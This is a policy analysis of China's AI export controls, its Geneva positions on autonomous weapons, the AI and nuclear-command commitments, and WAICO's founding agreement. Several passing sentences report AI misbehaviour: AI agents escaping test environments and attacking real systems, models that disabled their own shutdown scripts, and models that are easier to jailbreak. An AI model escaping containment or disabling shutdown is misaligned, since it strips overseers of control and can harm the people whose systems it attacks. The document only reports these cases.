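These arrangements are still a draft, on which the ministries took comments until 15 November, but one part already applies. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including exports already under way, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision that came with such a system and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. Registration also covers a change of ownership to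 a foreign buyer. After Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore, Beijing had to use an investment review to reverse the deal. Under the new rules, it could use export control instead.

The commerce ministry gave several reasons for the controls, including ensuring that AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports its spokesperson's argument that malicious-code technology could threaten both national security and "the shared security of humanity" if criminals or hostile groups obtained it. This argument is sound for malicious-code technology but much weaker for the designs of three-dimensional flash memory, which Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* lists among the restricted technologies. A foreign company's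 learning to stack memory chips would not cause an AI system to escape its operators' control. The Chinese analysts in that article give a more convincing reason for the controls, which is to prevent the outflow of core technologies.

ChinaTalk divides the controls into those that mainly protect intellectual property, such as controls on large models and chips, and those that mainly protect state security, such as controls on training data, cyber capabilities and minority languages. Chinese officials may see little difference between the two, since ChinaTalk also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property affects national security. Before the draft appeared, Rebecca Arcesati noted in the DigiChina forum that it was unclear whether the talk of export controls came from worry about alignment or about leaking know-how. The published list fits worry about leaks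 better than worry about alignment.

The ministries propose automatic licences for new open-weight releases, which also suggests that loss of control is not their main concern. If it were, regulators would examine these releases most closely, because nobody can recall published weights. The ministries have a commercial and diplomatic reason to make licensing automatic. Kendra Schaefer argues in the same forum that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

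The automatic licence may nevertheless give the state some influence. Companies have to notify the ministry before a release, so officials can ask questions about it or, if they later tighten the rules, refuse it. In July, Trivium China discussed reports that the ministry had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how companies release their weights. So far the ministry has let releases proceed. On 22 October, a social media account of the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

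## Human control of weapons and nuclear decisions

China's draft export controls would ban the export of AI agents for defence systems but would not limit what its own armed forces may build. The government has explained its position on such limits mainly in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a drone is not autonomous if a remote operator makes the targeting decisions, and that an autonomous weapon does not have to use AI.

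In China's papers for these talks, a weapon can be under human control even if nobody approved the particular attack. The most important condition is that a person can stop it.

### The five features of an unacceptable weapon

China supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). On 13 April 2018 its delegates said they wished to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and campaigners added China to their list of countries calling for one, according to a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018). CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could still have developed and stockpiled the weapons.

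China also submitted a paper in 2018 that described lethal autonomous weapons by five features, which Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, quotes. The list returned almost unchanged in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022):

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill, and has the means to use it.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
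- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, there is no way to stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** by interacting with its surroundings it learns on its own, and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

The last feature comes closest to what China's AI regulators later described as loss of control. Diplomats wrote it down six years before the first AI Safety Governance Framework.

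In its 2018 paper, China used the five features to define all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked one of them arguably fell outside the discussion. In its 2022 paper, China used them to define only the "unacceptable" kind and added a category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons that states should regulate. These may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. China said this means that people can use them securely and reliably and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

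The 2022 paper is not entirely clear about whether a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. One paragraph says the basic characteristics of such weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. That could widen the category, if other features might also make a weapon unacceptable, or narrow it, if a weapon must have the five and perhaps others. The next paragraph is clearer, proposing a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a bulletin by disarmament campaigners, also interprets the paper as requiring all five. Gerald Mako of Cambridge University writes in Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China kept this requirement through the 2025 sessions.

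The paper has no rule for weapons that fall between its two categories. An example would be a weapon that attacks only tanks and never learns, but that nobody can call back after launch. China's proposed ban doesn't cover it, because it is neither indiscriminate nor evolving, but it doesn't count as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

China suggested modeling the ban on the treaty's protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol prohibits the use and transfer of the lasers but not their development, so a ban that copied it closely would still let laboratories develop even the worst autonomous weapons. In the 2022 paper, China asks countries only for more "self-restraint" in research.

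### A drone that picks its own target

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a drone that carries an explosive charge, circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Its software compares images from its camera with stored images of armoured vehicles, and the drone attacks the first match. An operator watches from a base and can recall the drone until it begins its final dive.

| Feature | Does this drone have it? |
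|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes |
| Autonomy | Probably not. The operator doesn't choose the target, but she can intervene during the task |
| Impossibility of termination | No. She can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | Not by design, though it may mistake a tractor for a tank |
| Evolution | No. Its software doesn't change in flight |

The drone clearly has one of the five features, so China's ban would not apply. It would count as acceptable if it also complied with the laws of war.

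If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer recall the drone. It then fails the acceptable category's requirement that humans can suspend it "at any time". A lawyer could still argue that the operation isn't impossible to terminate, because the designers provided a way to do so and it has merely failed. The makers could program the drone to fly home when it loses contact, but armies have a reason not to want that, since an autonomous drone is most useful when the enemy has cut communications. China's 2022 paper lists reducing dependence on humans and improving survival on the battlefield as main purposes of autonomy.

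An ordinary landmine comes closer to meeting the proposed ban's definition than the drone does. It kills, needs no operator, can't be called off from a distance, and explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. It falls outside the ban only because it can't learn. States regulate mines under other rules, but the comparison shows how much China's definition excludes by requiring evolution.

### Meaningful human control

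Campaigners and many governments prefer a wider standard, *meaningful human control*. Mako defines it as humans keeping enough oversight, judgement and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, especially choosing and attacking targets. Chinese delegates have also endorsed this standard in Geneva, he writes, but their two categories fit better with a person supervising the weapon than approving each attack.

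Under the wider standard, the recall button would not be enough to show that the operator had meaningful control of the loitering munition. We would also need to know whether she understood what the drone might attack, where and for how long, and whether she had time to notice a mistake. Her control might well be meaningful if she sent it over an empty desert for ten minutes to find tanks. But if she were supervising thirty other drones while it flew over a town for six hours, she could still press the button but probably would not know when to.

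Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). If engineers reprogrammed the drone to attack soldiers instead of tanks, both proposals would ban it, with or without a recall button, but it still would not count as unacceptable under China's test.

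Like China, other governments in the 2022 talks wanted to ban some weapons and regulate others. One proposal in the Reaching Critical Will bulletin would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, even if they do not kill indiscriminately or evolve. China's ban would cover far fewer weapons.

### The 2021 paper on military AI

In December 2021, China presented a broader position paper on the development, deployment and use of military AI. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called it the country's first proposal on the subject and the first of its kind under the Geneva treaty, according to CGTN (2021), the state broadcaster's international arm. Li asked countries to comply with humanitarian law and ethical norms. He also opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and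 territorial security, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

The objection to military superiority is about the balance of power between states rather than people's control over machines. A country could keep an officer in charge of every weapon and still seek superiority over its rivals. Beijing has an obvious interest in this principle while the United States has the stronger armed forces, although the principle would also restrain China if China took the lead.

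The 2022 paper repeats the call for prudence and adds some practical measures for weapons. It says that people who develop and use these weapons should be thoroughly trained, and that humans should interact with the weapon system as necessary at every stage from design to use. However, each country would choose its own measures according to its "national situation", and no outsider would check whether an acceptable weapon was under human control.

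### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly can't bind states on weapons, but its votes show which texts a government is willing to support. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
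| First Committee, 2024 | Military AI in general | 165 | 2 | 6 | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| First Committee, November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | not listed here | not listed here | Abstained |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Abstained |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Neither opposed nor abstained |

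The first result comes from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, the second from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the third from Mako. The United Nations recorded the two votes of December 2025. China was not among the nine states that voted against the resolution on nuclear command. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

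China appears comfortable with resolutions that discuss military AI in general terms, and most likely voted for them. It abstained on resolutions about autonomous weapons and nuclear command, which could lead to rules for particular systems. It was still less opposed than its main rivals, the United States and Russia, which voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. The title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* indicates that they also opposed that year's two resolutions on military AI and nuclear command.

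### Three summits and the Geneva decision

China became more reserved at the summits on responsible military AI, which a group of governments organises outside the UN. At The Hague in February 2023, it joined a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, it attended but did not endorse a more detailed "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the final declaration. None of these texts was legally binding, so fear of a legal obligation can't explain the refusals. China may have objected to the content or to the forum. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the Geneva talks that November, called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons.

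The Geneva forum also gives China more power over the result, because its members decide by consensus and any one of them can block an agreement. China says it supports a binding treaty, but only "when the conditions are mature", which Mako explains means after states agree on definitions and scope. The 2025 paper doesn't mention a binding treaty. It calls for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns".

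Before the members' review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations.

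Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations, which the conference president did not name, objected to the word "negotiate", and the members settled on "develop". China at least did not block the decision, and the result suits its stated position because the talks stay in Geneva, the experts will work out which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate, and nobody has to accept a binding treaty yet. The fit doesn't show that China brought about the result, since American and Russian opposition might have been enough.

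### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

China's most specific commitment concerns nuclear weapons. Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, both presidents saw a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, which China had never made before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report.

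Zhu, Feng and other scholars in Beijing (2023) had proposed, in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that China and the United States might agree not to hand nuclear command and control systems to AI. Their proposal was similar to the Lima statement but wider, because command and control includes the sensors, communications and analysis that a leader relies on as well as the decision to fire.

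The Lima commitment usefully rules out a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it does not limit AI in the steps before the decision. For example, an AI early-warning system could wrongly report to a president that two hundred missiles will land in twelve minutes and recommend an immediate counterattack. If the president agreed, a human would have made the decision and nobody would have broken the commitment, even though the AI might have caused the war.

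It also leaves aside a danger that could arise even with humans in charge throughout. Zhu and colleagues discuss research suggesting that AI could help a country find and track its rival's nuclear forces. A government that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might feel pressure to fire them early. This danger may matter more to China than to the United States because China has a smaller arsenal and officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

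The same paper questions how much such pledges are worth. It describes American assurances about nuclear command as not very credible, because the US military was also adding AI to aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. It also notes that a state can publish principles and promise restraint to reduce moral criticism. These doubts mainly concerned American policy, but they also apply to China, which has published no means for others to check its side of the Lima commitment.

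### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He also said both governments accept that a person must be involved before any "major military operation" begins, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

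The Chinese account doesn't mention the military. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

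| Source | What it reports about AI | Does it mention military decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, to CNBC | Humans must be involved in military decisions, and AI must not be autonomous in major military actions | Yes |
| Trump, to NBC | Some limits are good, at least at a minimum | No |
| Xinhua's account | Closer coordination, with AI always under human control | No |
| Joint declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin | Nothing | No |

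Trump's own description was vague. When NBC asked what he meant by minimum limits, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to a Hong Kong news report (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, lists no defence official among those who accompanied either president.

Bessent was in the meeting, so his account deserves some weight. Xi may well have said what Bessent reports, since it fits what Chinese diplomats have said at the Geneva talks for years, and Chinese summaries often leave things out. But Bessent was also presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. His account is good evidence that the subject came up and that Xi didn't object, though only weak evidence that China accepted a new obligation.

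The wording would be hard to apply in any case. Bessent referred to "any" military decision and to "major" actions in the same sentence. A drone strike on one vehicle involves a military decision but probably isn't a major action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who switches on a system in the morning is involved in whatever it attacks that afternoon, but may not control those attacks.

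Trump and Xi's joint declaration with Putin, signed the same day, deals with nuclear weapons but not with AI, as the Greek news site Newsbomb points out. The three leaders said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The Chinese, American and Russian governments all published the declaration, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. China has always refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) explains. If the dialogue begins, it would be an obvious place to discuss AI in early warning. At the White House in September, Xi had also asked for regular contact between the Chinese and American militaries,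 according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*.

### Faster decisions in the Chinese military

The Chinese military, like others, wants AI to save time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that it has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. According to CNAS, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms in April 2018, on the same day that China's delegates called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The call could still have been sincere, because the proposed ban covered only use and a drone swarm need not have all five features in the diplomats' definition. But the military was already testing the kind of autonomy that this definition would have allowed.

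Liao worries that commanders under the pressure of war will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain with people. Suppose a system proposes forty targets in ten minutes and an officer must approve each one, which gives him fifteen seconds per target. He can reject any target or stop the process, so he is "involved" and the system meets China's test for an acceptable weapon. But if checking a target properly takes five minutes, he must either mostly trust the machine or give up the speed the army bought the system for.

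Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments in September 2026 to approach military AI with caution to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times. Such appeals often fail because, as Zhu and colleagues describe, states that fear falling behind may loosen their safety limits and even accept weapons that nobody has tested properly.

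Outsiders can't easily tell what limits the Chinese military places on its own weapons. China belongs to a treaty that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but Mako notes that it reveals very little about its reviews, and that other major powers share little about theirs. Chinese officers may therefore impose stricter limits on their weapons than China's diplomats ask of others, or much looser ones.

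The Party's interest in obedient AI extends to weapons, because if nobody could recall a weapon, neither the officer who launched it nor the Central Military Commission could control it. The "human" in charge of a Chinese weapon is an officer in the Party's chain of command. Keeping weapons under human control therefore also helps keep the army under Party control, as long as officers and their superiors agree.

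### Would the ban cover anything China wants to build?

Critics say China has proposed to ban weapons it would never want. In 2018, Lawfare called China's definition of these weapons very narrow. Mako argues that China takes almost no risk by requiring all five features, because the ban leaves out many of the autonomous systems it is developing. A 2023 journal article, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, also finds that the definition sets an "extremely high threshold" for regulation.

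The five features support the critics, because a state could give up weapons that have all of them and lose almost nothing of military value. An army has little use for a weapon that kills regardless of target, since it would also attack the army's own soldiers, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Few commanders would want a weapon whose abilities grow in ways they didn't expect.

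Chinese delegates interviewed for that article don't consider the definition narrow. They expect rapid technical progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. This is easier to believe now than it was in 2018, because AI agents have since broken out of test environments and attacked real systems. But their argument addresses only one of the five features, the lack of human oversight. A weapon without oversight might still choose its targets carefully and never learn anything new, in which case China's ban would not apply to it.

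China makes a stronger case in its 2022 paper, arguing that civilian and military AI use much of the same technology, so a broad ban could harm peaceful research and weaken countries' legitimate defences. A surveillance drone that flies itself but carries no weapon raises no humanitarian concern. These are good reasons not to ban all autonomy, but they don't explain why states should prohibit a lethal weapon that nobody can stop only if it is also indiscriminate and evolving.

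The critics pay less attention to the requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. This requirement would be strict if it were binding, and could exclude underwater drones that lose contact with their base for days and aerial drones that keep attacking after the enemy jams their radio. It would also be harder to meet with AI models like those TC260 described in September 2026, which had disabled their own shutdown scripts. China could answer much of the criticism by asking the Geneva experts to write the requirement into the new instrument, with a test that other states could check. In 2022 it proposed instead that each country regulate such weapons for itself.

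## Human control in China's proposals at the United Nations and in its new AI organisation

China takes much the same position on civilian AI as it does in the weapons talks. It wants every country to accept human control as a principle and to decide for itself how to apply it. Since 2023 Chinese diplomats have usually also demanded that richer countries help poorer ones use AI and that no country withhold the technology from others.

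### From the "stop button" to the Action Plan

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, three months before Xi launched his Global AI Governance Initiative. China told the Council that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted countries to set up systems for risk warning and response, test AI throughout its life, and make sure people could press a "stop button" at critical moments.

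Zhang was more specific than Xi has been since, because engineers can test whether a stop button works. China's 2022 weapons paper set a similar condition for acceptable weapons, that people be able to suspend them at any time. But Zhang didn't say whether the company, its government or an international body should hold the button. He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. That comes closer to a limit on development than Xi's sentence about human control, though Zhang left the companies to judge which technologies he meant. In the same statement he criticised developed countries that form exclusive clubs and obstruct the technological progress of others.

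In November 2023, at a British summit on AI safety, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and attributed part of the danger to unintended problems in controlling models and aligning them with human intent. China had accepted a text about alignment well before Rebecca Arcesati asked whether its leaders worry about it. But the British hosts led the work on the declaration, so China's signature is weaker evidence of its government's views than a document the government drafted itself.

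Under the declaration, developers of frontier models have a strong responsibility to test them, but nobody has the right to check that they do. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that public bodies should help to test new models before release.

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China. The American resolution, in March, was about safe, secure and trustworthy systems. China's, on 1 July, was about "capacity-building", which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computers they need to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote and with American support. China also asked in its draft for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which in UN language is a polite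 way to object to export controls.

China then co-founded a diplomatic group around the resolution, the "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building at the UN, which met for a second time in 2025, according to Concordia AI. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) told the group in May 2026 that AI mattered greatly for the UN's development goals and that its governance had to keep pace with the times.

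The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, at that year's World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that Premier Li Qiang opened the event, a sign of backing from the central government. Most of the plan's 13 points cover areas such as infrastructure, data, industry and energy. The point on safety calls on countries to assess risks promptly, manage systems according to their type and level of risk, build ways to test them, and share information about threats and emergencies. Sharing this information could let a country learn from a failure abroad before suffering the same one. But the plan doesn't name a body to receive the reports or list the incidents governments should disclose.

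### How diplomats use the phrase

Chinese diplomats have adapted the phrase to each UN meeting. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it was essential to keep AI "under human control" and linked this to preventing lethal autonomous weapons, according to CoinGeek. At a Council meeting in December 2024, Fu Cong focused on access. He firmly opposed "discriminatory barriers" and insisted that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*, a China Daily report (Zhang, 2024).

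In August 2026, the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, attended a two-day meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an. Sun (2026), the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, mentioned China's research into AI legislation in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*.

Official remarks made after Xi's Shanghai speech, published by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, show how Chinese officials connect control with development. The speaker quotes Xi's sentence on human control and compares development and security to the two wings of a bird. The speaker adds that some AI models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and that countries should therefore work together to strengthen the safety baseline.

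The speaker first cites the 2023 measures on generative AI services, which include a clause on socialist values, to show that China takes security seriously. A foreign official who agreed that China's domestic record was a model of AI safety would therefore also be endorsing political censorship.

Sun Lei's appeal of September 2026 concerned military AI, which the UN's new civilian bodies may not discuss.

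Chinese scholars add that Western governments have lost interest in safety. Yao and his colleagues at Fudan point out that the AI summits in Paris and India concentrated on innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. The criticism is fair but incomplete. The same scholars find that promoting development has become the central theme of AI policy around the world, and they include China's policies in that trend.

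### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI in resolution 79/325. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks but don't tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all member states. At its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, they discussed the panel's preliminary findings.

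China joined the consensus behind the resolution. The two bodies suit its position because every state has a place in the Dialogue and neither body can give orders to a government. The panel could still help address the risk of loss of control if its scientists agreed on which dangers are real, because at present each government can rely on whichever experts it prefers.

Governments and outside groups wanted different things from the Dialogue. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,500 submissions, in which most non-government groups ranked safety first and governments gave priority to capacity-building. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. China's emphasis on development therefore fairly reflects what many governments ask for, though it also helps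 Chinese companies find customers.

### What the diplomatic principles permit and forbid

Chinese officials surround human control with three principles about how states should treat each other.

**True multilateralism** (真正的多边主义) means that all states make the rules, with the United Nations at the centre, and that groups of allies don't make rules for everyone else. The word "multilateral" also implies that governments do the negotiating. Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 writes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that China prefers this to "multistakeholder" forums, where companies, engineers and campaigners also take part. He thinks Beijing increasingly uses the phrase to justify parallel institutions that it leads.

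**Opposition to "overstretching" national security** (泛化国家安全) is the position that governments should not treat ordinary trade and research as threats. Chinese officials mainly have American chip controls in mind. Like Xi in Shanghai, they offer no test of which measures are legitimate.

**Respect for different governance models** means each state chooses its own laws and institutions for AI. It protects the European Union's AI Act as much as China's content rules.

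The table applies these principles to two cases. The answers are inferences, since Chinese officials have not set them out in this form.

| Principle | American limits on chip exports to China | Foreign inspectors in a Shanghai laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| True multilateralism | Forbidden if a few allies impose them, allowed if the UN does | Allowed under a treaty open to all states, forbidden if an alliance sends them |
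| No overstretching of national security | Forbidden in China's view, except perhaps for a narrow and proven threat | Allowed, unless China considers the demand a pretext for learning trade secrets |
| Respect for different governance models | Forbidden if the seller demands changes to China's AI laws in return | Allowed only if China consents |

None of the three principles rules out inspection. China has agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at some of its civilian nuclear sites and by the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In both cases it joined a treaty with most of the world's states and consented to the terms. It could accept AI inspections on the same basis, but it hasn't offered to.

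The principle about national security is harder to reconcile with human control. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so restricting chips is one of the few ways other countries could stop a laboratory that ignored an agreed limit. If China rejects such restrictions in general, it needs to propose another means of enforcement. China's own draft export controls also cite national security and cover designs for flash memory, which makes it harder for China to explain what counts as overstretching national security.

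Respect for different governance models works well enough while an AI system's effects stay in one country. Suppose an AI agent from a laboratory in one country broke into hospital computers in another. Under this principle, the second country could ask what had happened and whether it could happen again, but the first country's government would decide what to tell it.

### How WAICO works

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in his speech at the 2025 conference, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Thirteen of the signatories were in Asia, counting Russia, and ten were in Africa. The others were Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia.

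More countries soon joined them. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. SESEC also lists Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, which brought the total to 37. By November it was 38.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI with a "human-centric approach" and make it available to all; to expand cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment; to narrow the gap in access to AI; and to address the risks of AI together while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy systems. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI.

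These purposes do not include human control, although Xi had called on all countries to preserve it when he spoke the day after the signing. "Human-centric" is a weaker idea than human control. It means that AI should serve people, and an AI system could serve its users well for years even if no one could stop it.

The functions in Article 3 are mostly practical. WAICO is to match countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, build skills, encourage open-source projects, cooperate with other international organisations and help its work converge with the UN's. It may also align its members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. This last function is the most relevant to safety because members could use it to agree on common tests for dangerous AI behaviour.

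#### Voting

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all the members, which decides, and a Secretariat, which carries out the decisions. The Council may create subsidiary bodies and admit observers. It elects its chair with regard to geographical balance, and needs two-thirds of the members present in order to act. It tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members who are present and voting. Assuming that nobody abstains, the numbers work out like this:

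| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so a very small group could make WAICO's early decisions and write its procedures. Magliveras's worry about this is reasonable, but he understates the votes needed by rounding down. He warns that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, and a single vote among three. But 13 out of 20 is only 65 per cent, so the minimum is 14, and with two members present, one vote would be enough only if the other member abstained.

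China has no formal veto. If all 29 members attended a meeting, it would need nine other states to block a proposal, or 19 others to pass one. Its influence would come instead from being the host, the founder and by far the strongest AI power among the members.

#### Money and entry into force

Members will pay annual contributions based on their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also take their wealth into account. WAICO may earn revenue from its projects, and may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help fund an organisation that sets standards for its products, and other members would have to judge whether that was a distortion. A member can leave, but must give at least a year's notice.

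The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a decision published by Beijing Daily. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to ratify. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti, a Russian state news service.

It is less clear whether WAICO legally exists yet. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the founding agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two. The agreement requires three ratifications, and these reports document only China's and Russia's.

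### What developing countries are offered

At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc. China will also supply an AI weather-warning system. If all the training places went to WAICO's other 37 signatories and were split evenly, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry in Lesotho or Laos, but not to a country the size of Indonesia.

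China's open-weight models may matter more. Yao and his colleagues describe how the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and a Malaysian laboratory has adapted models from Z.ai. They present this as "sovereign" AI, and in one sense it is, because nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that runs on a Malaysian server. But Malaysia would still depend on China for replacement chips and better models. Yao and his colleagues also warn that North–South cooperation should not create new technological dependency.

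A country in Malaysia's position gains some human control this way, because its own officials and engineers can adapt the model, restrict its use and turn it off. They also take on the work of making it safe. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, cites studies which found that some leading Chinese models are easier to "jailbreak", or prompt into breaking their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing.

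### Doubts about WAICO, and support for it

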